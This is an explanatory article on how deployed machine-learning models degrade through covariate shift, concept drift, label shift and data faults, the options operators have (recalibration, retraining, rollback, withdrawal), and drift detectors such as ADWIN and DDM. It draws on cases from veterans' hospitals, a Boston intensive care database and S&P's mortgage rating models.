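# When a deployed AI model gets worse: the risks of doing nothing and the risks of retraining

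## What degradation is and what an operator can do about it

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into predictions using parameters that a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use these models to score payments for fraud, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and retailers use them to forecast demand. The language models behind chat assistants work on the same principle. A deployed model is one in everyday use, and its operator is the organisation that runs it. Degradation is a decline in how well a deployed model does its job, compared with an earlier period or with the level the job requires.

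An operator who finds a model degrading can wait, repair something, retrain the model on newer data, go back to an earlier version or switch the model off. Each choice can do harm. An untouched model may make more mistakes every week, while a retrained one may get things wrong that the old one got right or learn errors from the new data. The central dispute is whether doing nothing is usually the most dangerous choice, and the answer depends largely on what has changed around the model.

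### How an unchanged model gets worse

Most prediction models are frozen between training runs, meaning their parameters stay fixed even as new data arrives. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that healthcare still relies mainly on such models. A frozen model keeps giving the same answer to the same input, but that answer may no longer be right if the world has changed. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calls the gap between the frozen model and a hypothetical version that updated on every new observation "learning debt".

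In the standard description, X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome. For a payment, X includes the amount, time and merchant, and Y is whether the payment is fraudulent. The training data come from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives how often each combination of X and Y occurs.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), that leaves P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same, but the model fits dark scenes poorly because its training images included none. Not every change in the inputs does harm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines a mortality model using records from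 seven Toronto hospitals. An upgrade of the troponin blood test at two of them produced no detectable shift. Changes in how often one hospital ran two other blood tests did produce shifts, and the model's performance fell for several groups of patients.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. In a hypothetical retail example from Katz, a 20% price cut multiplied demand by 2.5 when the company trained its forecasting model. Then a competitor began running frequent promotions, and the same cut now multiplies demand by only 1.6. Total sales may look steady while the forecasts for promotion weeks are far too high.

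The outcome can also become more or less common, which the literature calls label shift. P(Y) changes, but the features of cases and of non-cases stay the same within each group. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of degradation in medicine, gives the example of a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and used where 20% do, which may predict risks that are too low. Bayes's rule gives the size of the error. The odds of sepsis have risen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, so every patient's odds should be multiplied by 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of 20%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of about 49%. Because the same factor applies to everyone, the ranking of patients by risk doesn't change.

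Data corruption is a fault in the data feed that alters what the model receives, while the relation the model should capture stays the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service, partly from how much they listen. If the step that joins users to their listening records fails, the system fills the gaps with zeros, and loyal subscribers look like people who have stopped listening. The same fall in recorded activity could also occur because people really are listening less and are therefore more likely to leave. A real change in subscribers may call for retraining, but a failed join may call for a repair instead, so the operator also has to work out which one caused the fall.

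Real events often mix these kinds. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that relies on whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test. A new policy of testing more patients changes the inputs and also their relation to sepsis, because an order no longer signals much suspicion. A successful model can also cause drift itself. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that if doctors act on a high risk score and prevent the event, the score then looks too high.

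"Drift" in the broad sense means any change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and outcome. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Subasri and colleagues use "data drift" only for gradual changes, and Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, use "drift" only for changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

### A worked example and the measures

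In an invented example, a bank's fraud model scores 10,000 payments a day, of which 50 are fraudulent. It used to catch 80% of the frauds, or 40 a day, and now catches 70%, or 35. Each missed fraud costs the bank $200, so the five extra misses cost $1,000 a day.

This decline barely changes accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. If the number of honest payments stopped by mistake stays the same, accuracy drops by five payments in 10,000, or 0.05 of a percentage point. A program that approved every payment would be 99.5% accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer an outcome is, the easier it is to achieve high accuracy by predicting that it never happens.

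Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, fell from 80% to 70%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model does not flag, here the share of the 9,950 honest payments that go through. The two trade off against each other because a fraud model outputs a probability and the bank picks the threshold above which it stops a payment. The bank could recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but it would also stop more honest payments. Choosing a threshold therefore requires judging how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. For example, when a model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery. They thereby accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

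Two further measures assess the predicted probabilities themselves. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank cases above non-cases. Its usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest payment, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten payments scored at 10% turns out to be fraudulent.

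A model can rank patients well by risk and still estimate their risks badly. In a hypothetical example from the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every probability in the tumour model by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but the model would then advise against the operation even for a woman at extremely high risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a milder case with EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, using data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and observed mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so an operator monitoring only the AUC would have missed the problem.

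How much poor calibration matters depends on how the bank uses the scores. It matters little if investigators just take the hundred highest-scoring payments each day, but it leads to bad decisions if the bank weighs each probability against the harm of annoying a customer.

### The possible responses

Research on drift, Sadeghian and colleagues observe, mostly treats the decision as a choice between retraining and not retraining. Operators have more options than that. Roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, judged by how far each one departs from business as usual, they are:

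1. Monitored waiting. The operator keeps the model now in use, the incumbent, on purpose after a warning, watches it more closely and sets a date or a threshold for the next decision.

2. Repairing the data feed. Engineers mend the failed join or reconnect a renamed field, and the model's parameters stay as they are. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that faults of this sort can look like degradation in a model that is still sound.

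3. Recalibration. The operator corrects the probabilities without refitting the model. The common logistic method takes the log-odds of each old prediction, multiplies them by one number and adds another, with both numbers fitted to recent outcomes. As long as the multiplier is positive the ranking survives, so the AUC cannot improve. When Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recalibrated the tumour model, which had been predicting too few malignancies, its probabilities came closer to the observed frequencies. At the unchanged 10% threshold its sensitivity rose and its specificity fell.

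4. Retraining. The operator fits the model again, from scratch or from its present state, on newer data. The result is a candidate, which may or may not deserve to replace the incumbent. Retraining can change the ranking, which recalibration cannot, but it needs enough outcomes from after the change.

5. Rollback. The operator returns to an earlier version of the model or of the system around it. This is often cheap: in their simulations Sadeghian and colleagues priced a rollback at a fifth of a retraining. It undoes a bad update. Against a change in the world it is a weak remedy, since the earlier version rests on still older data.

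6. Restricted use. The model goes on working only where it still works well, or only as advice to a person who decides. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, names limits on use as one control for a model that has to go into service before its validation is complete.

7. Withdrawal. The operator takes the model out of use, for a time or for good, and a fallback does the work: simple rules, an older model, or people. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them, according to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

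Operators don't have to work through this list in order. A bank might switch off a badly broken model within the hour and retrain it afterwards. Some operators can't recalibrate or retrain a model they bought because, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny note, the licence may forbid it. A hospital with such a licence can ask the vendor for a new version and, in the meantime, wait, restrict the model or turn it off.

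A drop in measured performance does not always call for changing the model, either. The same authors followed a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center by counting how many patients it flagged for each one who had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt within 30 days. The monthly median was 19 during the first year. It jumped to 136 in February 2021, when the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, but stayed near 22 among the original patients. Whether 136 is tolerable depends on the burden of each screening and what it prevents. If it is too many, an obvious option is to return to the original group, which requires no retraining.

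### Three things that "inaction" can mean

An operator may not know that a model has got worse. This has been common in hospitals, where model maintenance has by default relied on complaints from users, as Davis, Embí and Matheny report. Complaints come late, and some errors give users nothing to complain about at first. A missed fraud, for example, looks like any other payment until the customer reads the statement. The time between a prediction and knowing the true outcome is called the label delay. For fraud, it lasts until an investigation, a customer's report or a reversed charge confirms what happened. For loan defaults, it can run to months, as Leest and colleagues note. Operators can't eliminate this delay, but running a consequential model with no plan to measure its performance is still a failure.

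Neglect occurs when the operator has figures showing that the model has got worse but doesn't act on them, because nobody is responsible for doing so or because everyone assumes the next scheduled update will fix the problem. At the invented bank, neglecting a decline for a year costs $365,000.

Monitored waiting, like doing nothing, leaves the model unchanged, and the two may look the same from outside. Sadeghian and colleagues build monitored waiting into their scheme as an "alert" with its own trigger and cost. An alert keeps the current model in service, but also passes the matter to a person and starts a second round of monitoring. They mean it for times when there are signs of drift but the recent outcomes are too few, too late or too unreliable for safe retraining.

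Waiting can be reasonable because a single bad day is weak evidence that the model has got worse. With 50 frauds a day and a true catch rate of 80%, the bank would catch 35 or fewer by chance on about one day in sixteen, if the frauds are independent of one another. Seven days in a row at 35 would be much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a weekly total that low far less than once in ten thousand weeks. Waiting a week for that evidence costs the bank about $7,000 if the decline is real, and more if the reversed charges take another month to come in.

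## The case that doing nothing is the greater danger

The case for acting is that a degraded model makes extra mistakes every day it runs, whereas the operator pays for an update once. People who rely on the model have no reason to trust it less, because a bad prediction looks just like a good one. Once somebody notices the decline, the operator can foresee further harm, so leaving the model on becomes a deliberate choice. Other people build on the faulty outputs, which makes repair harder. A fraudster who has found a weakness in the model can also keep exploiting it.

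*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a post from the risk team at the payments company Cash App, makes the central economic argument that retraining is expensive but letting performance decline can cost even more. The post doesn't claim that decline usually costs more, and the evidence for that stronger claim varies a good deal across the case against doing nothing.

### Losses that recur

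The invented bank from the previous section loses $1,000 a day to fraud that its model used to catch. Suppose that retraining, testing and releasing a new model costs $60,000. The bank recovers that cost in 60 days if the new model prevents the whole daily loss, or in 120 days if it prevents half.

This reasoning assumes that the decline will last. A dip that ended on its own after two weeks would cost the bank $14,000, far less than the update. The reasoning also assumes that the update will keep working, but a retrained model gets worse over time too, so the bank has to keep paying for updates. For this reason, Cash App compares entire retraining schedules over a period, weighing the cost of every update against the accumulated cost of poor predictions.

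*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reported that models left without updates got worse in 91% of 128 cases. This is the most quoted figure on how often such models decline. Each case paired one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets. The models predicted the next day's weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks. For each simulated deployment, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on data from the year before it, and tested the model on data from some days or months later. They divided the model's squared error on the later data by its squared error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 means no decline and a ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled.

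The 91% comes from models that were never deployed or maintained, whereas many operators do update theirs, so it doesn't measure how many deployed models fail. The researchers chose the datasets for their long, complete records. Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets, so 104 of the 128 cases come from two kinds of problem. Vela and colleagues also don't say how much the error had to grow for a case to count as degraded, and a slightly larger error in a forecast of tomorrow's humidity may do no harm. In one respect the figure could be too low, because they left out datasets with abrupt changes.

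On the same weather data, a neural network predicted well for a year and then broke down, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. So an operator can't conclude that a particular model is failing just because the data has changed, or that a model will stay accurate in its second year because it was accurate in its first.

An abrupt change of the kind they excluded does appear in a public database of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) trained models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from later three-year periods. The models' main task was to predict the onset of sepsis six hours ahead. Epic and Dascena sell sepsis models but keep their code private, so the researchers built imitations from the companies' published lists of inputs. Epic's list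 has more than 40 items, including existing diagnoses, while Dascena's has only six vital signs and the patient's age.

The table gives the AUC of the neural networks in each period, averaged for sepsis over three training runs.

| Neural network trained on 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Epic inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Sepsis, Epic inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
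| Sepsis, Dascena inputs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Stay of three days or more | 0.661 | 0.635 | 0.623 | 0.564 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.777 |

In the last period, 2017–2019, the model with the full Epic list ranked patients little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.525. The main cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. The model had been trained only on the old codes and could not interpret the new ones. When the researchers removed the codes and retrained the model, its AUC for the same period rose to 0.671. Removing them sacrificed little accuracy, since in models trained on all years together the codes raised the AUC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

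This is good evidence that a model left unchanged can fail badly and stay broken for years, but poor evidence that models generally do. The model that used a handful of vital signs lost only 0.016, and the one that predicted death improved. Yang and colleagues caution that their results don't describe the performance of the commercial products, and that a real hospital might have retrained its model during that time.

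Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, has suggested that such tools carry a notice of how fast their AUC falls and how often to retrain them, according to Halamka and Cerrato's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*. But the Epic imitation's AUC barely changed for several years and then collapsed, so there was no steady rate of decline to put on a notice.

### Outputs that look the same

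The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the largest health system in the United States, provides the best evidence on misplaced trust. Its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) algorithm scores more than five million veterans by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version of the algorithm, fitted to 2016 data, to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans. They took veterans' scores from each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked who had been hospitalized or died by the following March.

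The CAN score is a percentile, and a veteran who scores 90 or more counts as high risk. The high-risk list therefore always holds about a tenth of all veterans, however well or badly the model works, so a manager couldn't tell from the list's length that the model had gotten worse.

The make-up of the list did change. Of the veterans on it in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% for the 2020 scores. This share is called the positive predictive value. Over the same years, the false-positive rate, the share of veterans without an event whom the model flagged anyway, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. In a population of this size, that meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

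Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and they describe the drift up to 2019 as relatively minor. The larger changes came in 2020–2021, when the pandemic had moved much care from clinics to the telephone and emptied hospital beds. But in their yearly figures, the largest drop in positive predictive value, from 18.5% to 15.7%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, a gap that neither of their two shorter periods covers. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just reaching American hospitals, so the pandemic can hardly explain the whole drop.

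A lower event rate explains most of the fall in positive predictive value. In the first year 3.8% of veterans had an event, compared with 3.0% in the last. The model caught about 48% of the events in both years. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the lower event rate alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 14.4%, close to the observed 14.3%. The AUC also stayed stable. The model did become miscalibrated among the patients at highest risk, where its probabilities matter most, but its ability to identify the right people barely changed.

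Even so, the study shows how a steady number can mislead. The Veterans Health Administration tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. Kolla and colleagues recomputed a version of that measure, which was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who received this care, the share who neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. In an HMP Global Learning Network interview, *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, co-author Ravi Parikh said policymakers could conclude that the quality of care was holding steady when the group being measured had changed. He added that correction too often comes only after a retrospective study has exposed the problem.

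However, users don't always keep trusting a failing model. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's original sepsis model, but it sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched it off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. The model performed poorly in practice from early on rather than declining slowly, but it shows that people who get too many alerts stop paying attention and may then miss the correct ones too. The assumption that users will keep trusting a model therefore holds best for failures they don't easily notice, such as a missed fraud or a list of constant length that slowly fills with the wrong names.

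### Knowing, and carrying on

An operator who knows that a model has gotten worse and keeps using it is responsible for that choice. This doesn't mean the operator should have retrained the model, because they would also have been responsible for a harmful update.

Outside medicine, there are few detailed records of organisations that kept using a model they knew was out of date, perhaps because companies seldom have reason to publish them. One exception is the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), which judged the safety of bonds backed by American home loans before the financial crisis of 2008. It estimated likely losses with statistical models fitted to data on past loans. Frank Raiter, who ran this part of the business from 1995 to 2005, recalled in his written statement to Congress, *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (Raiter, 2008), that S&P had planned to update its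 main model every year. The version released around 1999 used about 900,000 loans. Analysts built a better one in 2001 from 2.5 million loans and another by early 2004 from 9.5 million, which covered the newer and riskier kinds of mortgage. S&P used neither, as far as he knew.

He gives mundane reasons for this. Updates required money and staff, a senior colleague doubted that the firm needed data on individual loans, and S&P already rated over 90% of the market in many periods, so a more accurate model would bring in no extra revenue. In his opinion, the newer models would have given earlier warning of the losses to come.

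Raiter was recalling events years later and gave approximate dates. *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, a report on the trade site Risk.net, pointed out that he had also testified about mortgage ratings in November 2003 without raising these concerns.

The evidence is firmer for a related model, which S&P used to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that repackage other bonds. The US Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which S&P agreed to in a 2015 settlement, records that the company slowed the release of an updated version in July 2005 after an investment bank warned of lost business. In early 2007 the staff who monitored existing mortgage bonds saw defaults rising fast. On 7 February they recommended a public warning on parts of about 30 deals. A committee that included people from the group rating new bonds cut this to 11. S&P continued to issue and confirm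 ratings for CDOs made largely of such bonds until 10 July, when it announced a review of 612 classes of bonds. During that time it did not adjust its criteria for the downgrades its own analysts expected.

S&P and its parent paid $1.375 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the states. PBS reported that the settlement did not require S&P to admit wrongdoing, and that the department estimated inflated ratings had contributed to at least $5 billion in losses at federally insured institutions. Nobody can say how much of that loss newer models would have prevented, because lenders, investment banks and investors all made their own decisions, and S&P's management overrode its analysts as well as neglecting its software. The case is a strong example of foreseeable harm, but it does not show how much harm an ageing model does.

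### Delay and adversaries

The same history gives some support to the claim that delay makes repair harder. Raiter points out that S&P also sold its mortgage model to lenders, banks and investors and promised them the same answers that its own analysts got. As more users planned around the old model, a new version would disrupt more of them. Subprime lending (loans to borrowers with weak credit), which the model helped price, also grew from $35 billion in 1995 to $807 billion in 2005. Raiter thinks that correcting the model earlier could have made some of the worst products too expensive to sell before they grew large enough to destabilize the financial system.

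Although waiting lets the damage grow, it can also improve the repair when a model needs fresh outcomes to learn from. At Beth Israel, a team retraining in November 2015 would have had one month of patients with the new diagnosis codes. A year later, it would have had thirteen months.

The claim about adversaries is plausible, but measurements are scarce. Cash App says drift is especially a problem for models that look for bad activity, because the people they target change their behaviour, but it gives no figures. A fraudster who learns that payments below a certain size go through can keep exploiting that weakness, causing further losses, until the model changes. An update closes that gap but may open another, so this is a reason to update regularly rather than just once.

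The S&P papers show a milder version, in which paying customers took advantage of a lenient model. The bank that objected to the 2005 update said the existing version gave the "best" ratings of the three main agencies for certain pools of low-rated assets, presumably meaning best for the sellers. Anyone assembling such a pool had reason to take it to the agency with the most lenient model. The Justice Department also alleged that one analyst privately described a loophole in the CDO model "big enough to drive a Mack truck through", according to Financial Advisor's *McGraw Hill Defense Seen as Diversion Against U.S. Fraud Claims*. By the department's account, the loophole came from S&P's decision about how the model treated certain assets, so the model's age alone did not cause it.

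### Who bears the errors

A model's average performance can stay level while its predictions for one group get steadily worse. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) use the term "fairness drift" for when the gap between groups changes over time. They looked for it in 1.74 million operations at veterans' hospitals. Using data from 2013, they trained models to predict three outcomes within 30 days of surgery: death, an unplanned return to hospital, and pneumonia. They checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. They left one copy of each model unchanged and updated a second copy whenever a monitoring program detected that its calibration had worsened for patients overall.

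Gaps between groups shifted over time in both copies. Updating improved overall performance more than fairness. When a gap was opening, updating sometimes restored the earlier balance and sometimes widened the gap further. This may be partly because the procedure could keep or recalibrate a model but never refitted it. A single correction for everyone can't follow a group whose risks have moved in a different direction from the rest.

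Some gaps were there from the start. In the 2013 test data, the share of cases the pneumonia model caught was about 18 percentage points lower for women than for men. That figure was very uncertain because women made up under a tenth of the patients. An operator generally needs longer to notice that a model is failing a small group, and people in that group bear the errors in the meantime.

Vela and colleagues report something similar in their model of waiting times, where a patient's sex could raise the predicted wait, lower it or make no difference, depending on when they had trained the model. Because the result concerns models trained at different dates, it is a warning about retraining as much as about neglect. None of this work traces an injury or a refused service to a gap that opened after deployment. It supports checking each group separately before and after an update, but it doesn't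 show that updating is fairer than leaving the model alone. Davis, Walsh and Matheny had already listed as an open question whether, and when, a change in fairness should lead an operator to pause a tool.

### Reasons to leave a model alone

A model's decline may reverse on its own. In simulations by Vela and colleagues, the errors of some models for flight delays and clinic waits rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even though the original data had shown no visible seasons. An operator who retrained when errors peaked might have spent money on a problem that was about to go away. A hurried operator may also train only on the latest few months. When the researchers gave a weather model three months of data instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell more regularly and peaked higher. Still, a later recovery doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime, so waiting for one makes sense only if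 that harm is tolerable.

Even a degraded model may be better than whatever would replace it. Veterans on the 2020 high-risk list were about 4.8 times as likely to enter hospital or die as veterans in general, nearly the same multiple as in 2016. A clinic that dropped the list and chose patients at random would have done far worse. By contrast, the Epic imitation at Beth Israel was barely better than chance by the end, with an AUC of 0.525. This objection is stronger against switching off a model that has no good replacement than against repairing it while it runs.

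A fall in a metric does not necessarily mean that anyone has been harmed. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), researchers from the software company Dedalus HealthCare and their partners tested six models that predicted delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They found no significant change in AUC from year to year, even during the pandemic. At one hospital, however, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. Sepsis was no more common in 2021 than in 2018. About 1.7% of patients had it in both years, and fewer did in the years between.

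The researchers used decision-curve analysis to judge whether this mattered. The method credits a model for each true case it flags and subtracts a penalty, set by the alert threshold, for each false alarm. This hospital's threshold for sepsis was a risk of about 2.7%, at which about 36 false alarms cancel out one true case. Five more false alarms per hundred patients therefore lowered the score very little, and the researchers found no significant loss of usefulness. Nurses answering the extra alarms might set the penalty higher. The researchers also tested their own company's models on past records, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there was none.

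Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that a statistically significant improvement in a model's metrics may not improve anyone's health. By the same logic, patients may not be harmed when those metrics decline significantly. Parikh himself notes that palliative care can benefit people who are not close to death, so some of the "false positives" among veterans may have benefited from the mistake. At Beth Israel, the definition of sepsis depended partly on when staff took laboratory samples, and staff came to take fewer in the first hours of a stay, which may explain some of the measured decline. None of these studies measured how many deaths or injuries a better model would have prevented.

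### The version that holds up

This evidence doesn't show that inaction is usually the most dangerous choice. Showing that would require comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from updating across many real deployments. Davis, Dorn and colleagues used a similar method, running two copies of each model on the same patients, but they compared metrics rather than injuries, and their updates gave mixed results.

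A narrower claim holds up. Once an operator has credible evidence that a model's errors are causing continuing damage, it must justify leaving the model alone as fully as it would any other option. The operator should be able to say what harm the delay is causing, what the delay is for, and when it will end. In the spring of 2007, S&P's managers could have described the harm only by admitting what their analysts expected. The claim doesn't favour retraining over a repaired data feed, a shorter list or a temporary limit on use.

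How long the operator can wait depends on how fast the losses grow and whether anyone can reverse them. If the hypothetical bank is losing $1,000 a day, it can afford to spend a week finding the cause. If it were losing $1,000 a minute, that week would cost about $10 million, and the bank would do better to limit the model or switch to a fallback before looking for the cause.

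## Finding out what has gone wrong before responding

To find out why its model is missing more frauds, the hypothetical bank should first check that the increase is more than chance, then that the data feed is intact, and then whether anyone has started using the model on new people or for a new purpose. After that, it should check the model's performance on separate groups of customers, and finally compare the current model with a small one fitted to recent data. The early checks take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary. A failed join in the data would also distort any comparison between models until someone fixed it.

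### Whether the fall is more than chance

The bank's model used to catch 80% of frauds, and yesterday it caught 70%. The standard error of a catch rate, which measures how much the rate varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of frauds. For one day's 50 frauds, it is about 5.7 percentage points. A 10-point fall is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. For a week's 350 frauds, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and the same fall is nearly five standard errors, so the catch rate has clearly dropped. The bank should decide beforehand how many days of data to use, because a manager who checks every morning will eventually see a large fall by chance.

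Real figures can be harder to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny followed LACE+, a published model of the risk that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. Each month they divided the actual number of readmissions by the number the model predicted. The ratio showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year. The hospital may have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model's probabilities may have gone out of date. More patients may also have gone back to other hospitals, whose records the researchers didn't have. Vanderbilt used LACE+ to benchmark its quality of care, so if care had improved, recalibrating the model to local results would have hidden the improvement.

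Updating a model in response to noise can make it worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* includes a simulation in which the event rate stayed constant, and all the simulated updating methods left calibration further from its target than no updating did.

### What an alarm can establish

Software can repeat the first check continuously. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced a well-known method for this, called ADWIN. It keeps a window of recent results, for example a 1 for each missed fraud and a 0 for each caught one. As results arrive, it tries different splits of the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If they differ by too much, it drops the older part and signals a change. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after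 a shift, so nobody has to guess beforehand how quickly the error rate will change.

In the basic version, the difference between the older and newer parts of the window must exceed √(ln(4n/δ)/2m). Here n is the number of results in the window, δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the older and newer parts. Suppose the bank has 70 days of frauds at the old catch rate, or 3,500 cases, and sets δ at 5%. A 10-point fall then exceeds the threshold only after about 780 new frauds, or sixteen days, whereas a single planned comparison showed a clear fall after seven days. The method takes longer because it tests many ways of splitting the window and has to avoid constant false alarms.

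Drift detectors can raise false alarms or miss real changes. DDM, the Drift Detection Method, signals when the error rate rises a set number of standard deviations above its lowest level so far. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases. At its usual settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs in which nothing had changed, while ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. Oda then tuned the detectors to avoid raising alarms on unchanged streams, but could not do this for DDM. Even after tuning, the detectors that tracked errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed.

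An operator can't tell from an alarm of this kind what to do, because the detector receives only the model's errors and many causes can produce the same errors. Oda tested how much the cause matters by retraining after each alarm. Retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% where the rule linking inputs to outcomes had changed. Where only the inputs had changed, it used up 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

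Oda's own monitor is meant to distinguish the two situations using two classifiers trained to tell recent cases from older ones. One gets only the inputs, and the other also gets the outcomes. If the second classifier does better, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 9%, and Oda designed both the monitor and the artificial streams used to test it. The old model also remained right about the new inputs in those streams, whereas a daytime vision model used at night may well need retraining.

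Error counts can also miss a fall in calibration. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven types of model on admissions to veterans' hospitals. All of them kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but their probabilities became less accurate. The pattern gave some clue to the cause. Models of every type increasingly overestimated risk as events became rarer, whereas the kidney-injury models diverged when the links between predictors and outcomes changed.

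Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system for detecting such calibration drift. The system keeps a running calibration curve and adjusts it slightly as each outcome becomes known. The gap between a prediction and the curve measures miscalibration, and an adaptive window like ADWIN's tests whether that gap is growing. After an alarm, the operator still has to work out why the calibration changed, but can use the recent data left in the window to update the model. In simulations, the system detected drift accurately, and most of the data in these windows came from after the drift began.

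### When the outcomes come late

All these methods need true outcomes, so *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes performance tracking as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. If the bank takes 30 days to learn which payments were fraudulent, it loses about $30,000 before it sees the first outcomes from after the decline, and about $37,000 before it has a full week of them. A better detector can't shorten this delay. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, a changed relation was detected 2,300 cases after the change instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000 cases, it was detected after 3,300.

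The bank could pay investigators to check a random 5% of approved payments straight away. But the weakened model lets through only 15 frauds a day among nearly 10,000 approved payments, so the audit would find 0.75 a day on average, compared with 0.5 before. Telling those rates apart would take a month or more, and the ordinary fraud reports would have come in by then. Checking the payments that scored just below the threshold would find more frauds, but it wouldn't measure the overall catch rate.

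Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, had the same shortage of labels with a language model that sorts user requests into categories. A simulated audit of 5% of the model's automatic decisions gave about 25 labels for every 500 requests. Brom tested two drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. When Brom swapped the meanings of two pairs of categories, accuracy on the automatic decisions fell by 9.5 points, but ADWIN triggered essentially no retraining across 60 test streams. DDM triggered an average of two retrainings per stream even when nothing had changed.

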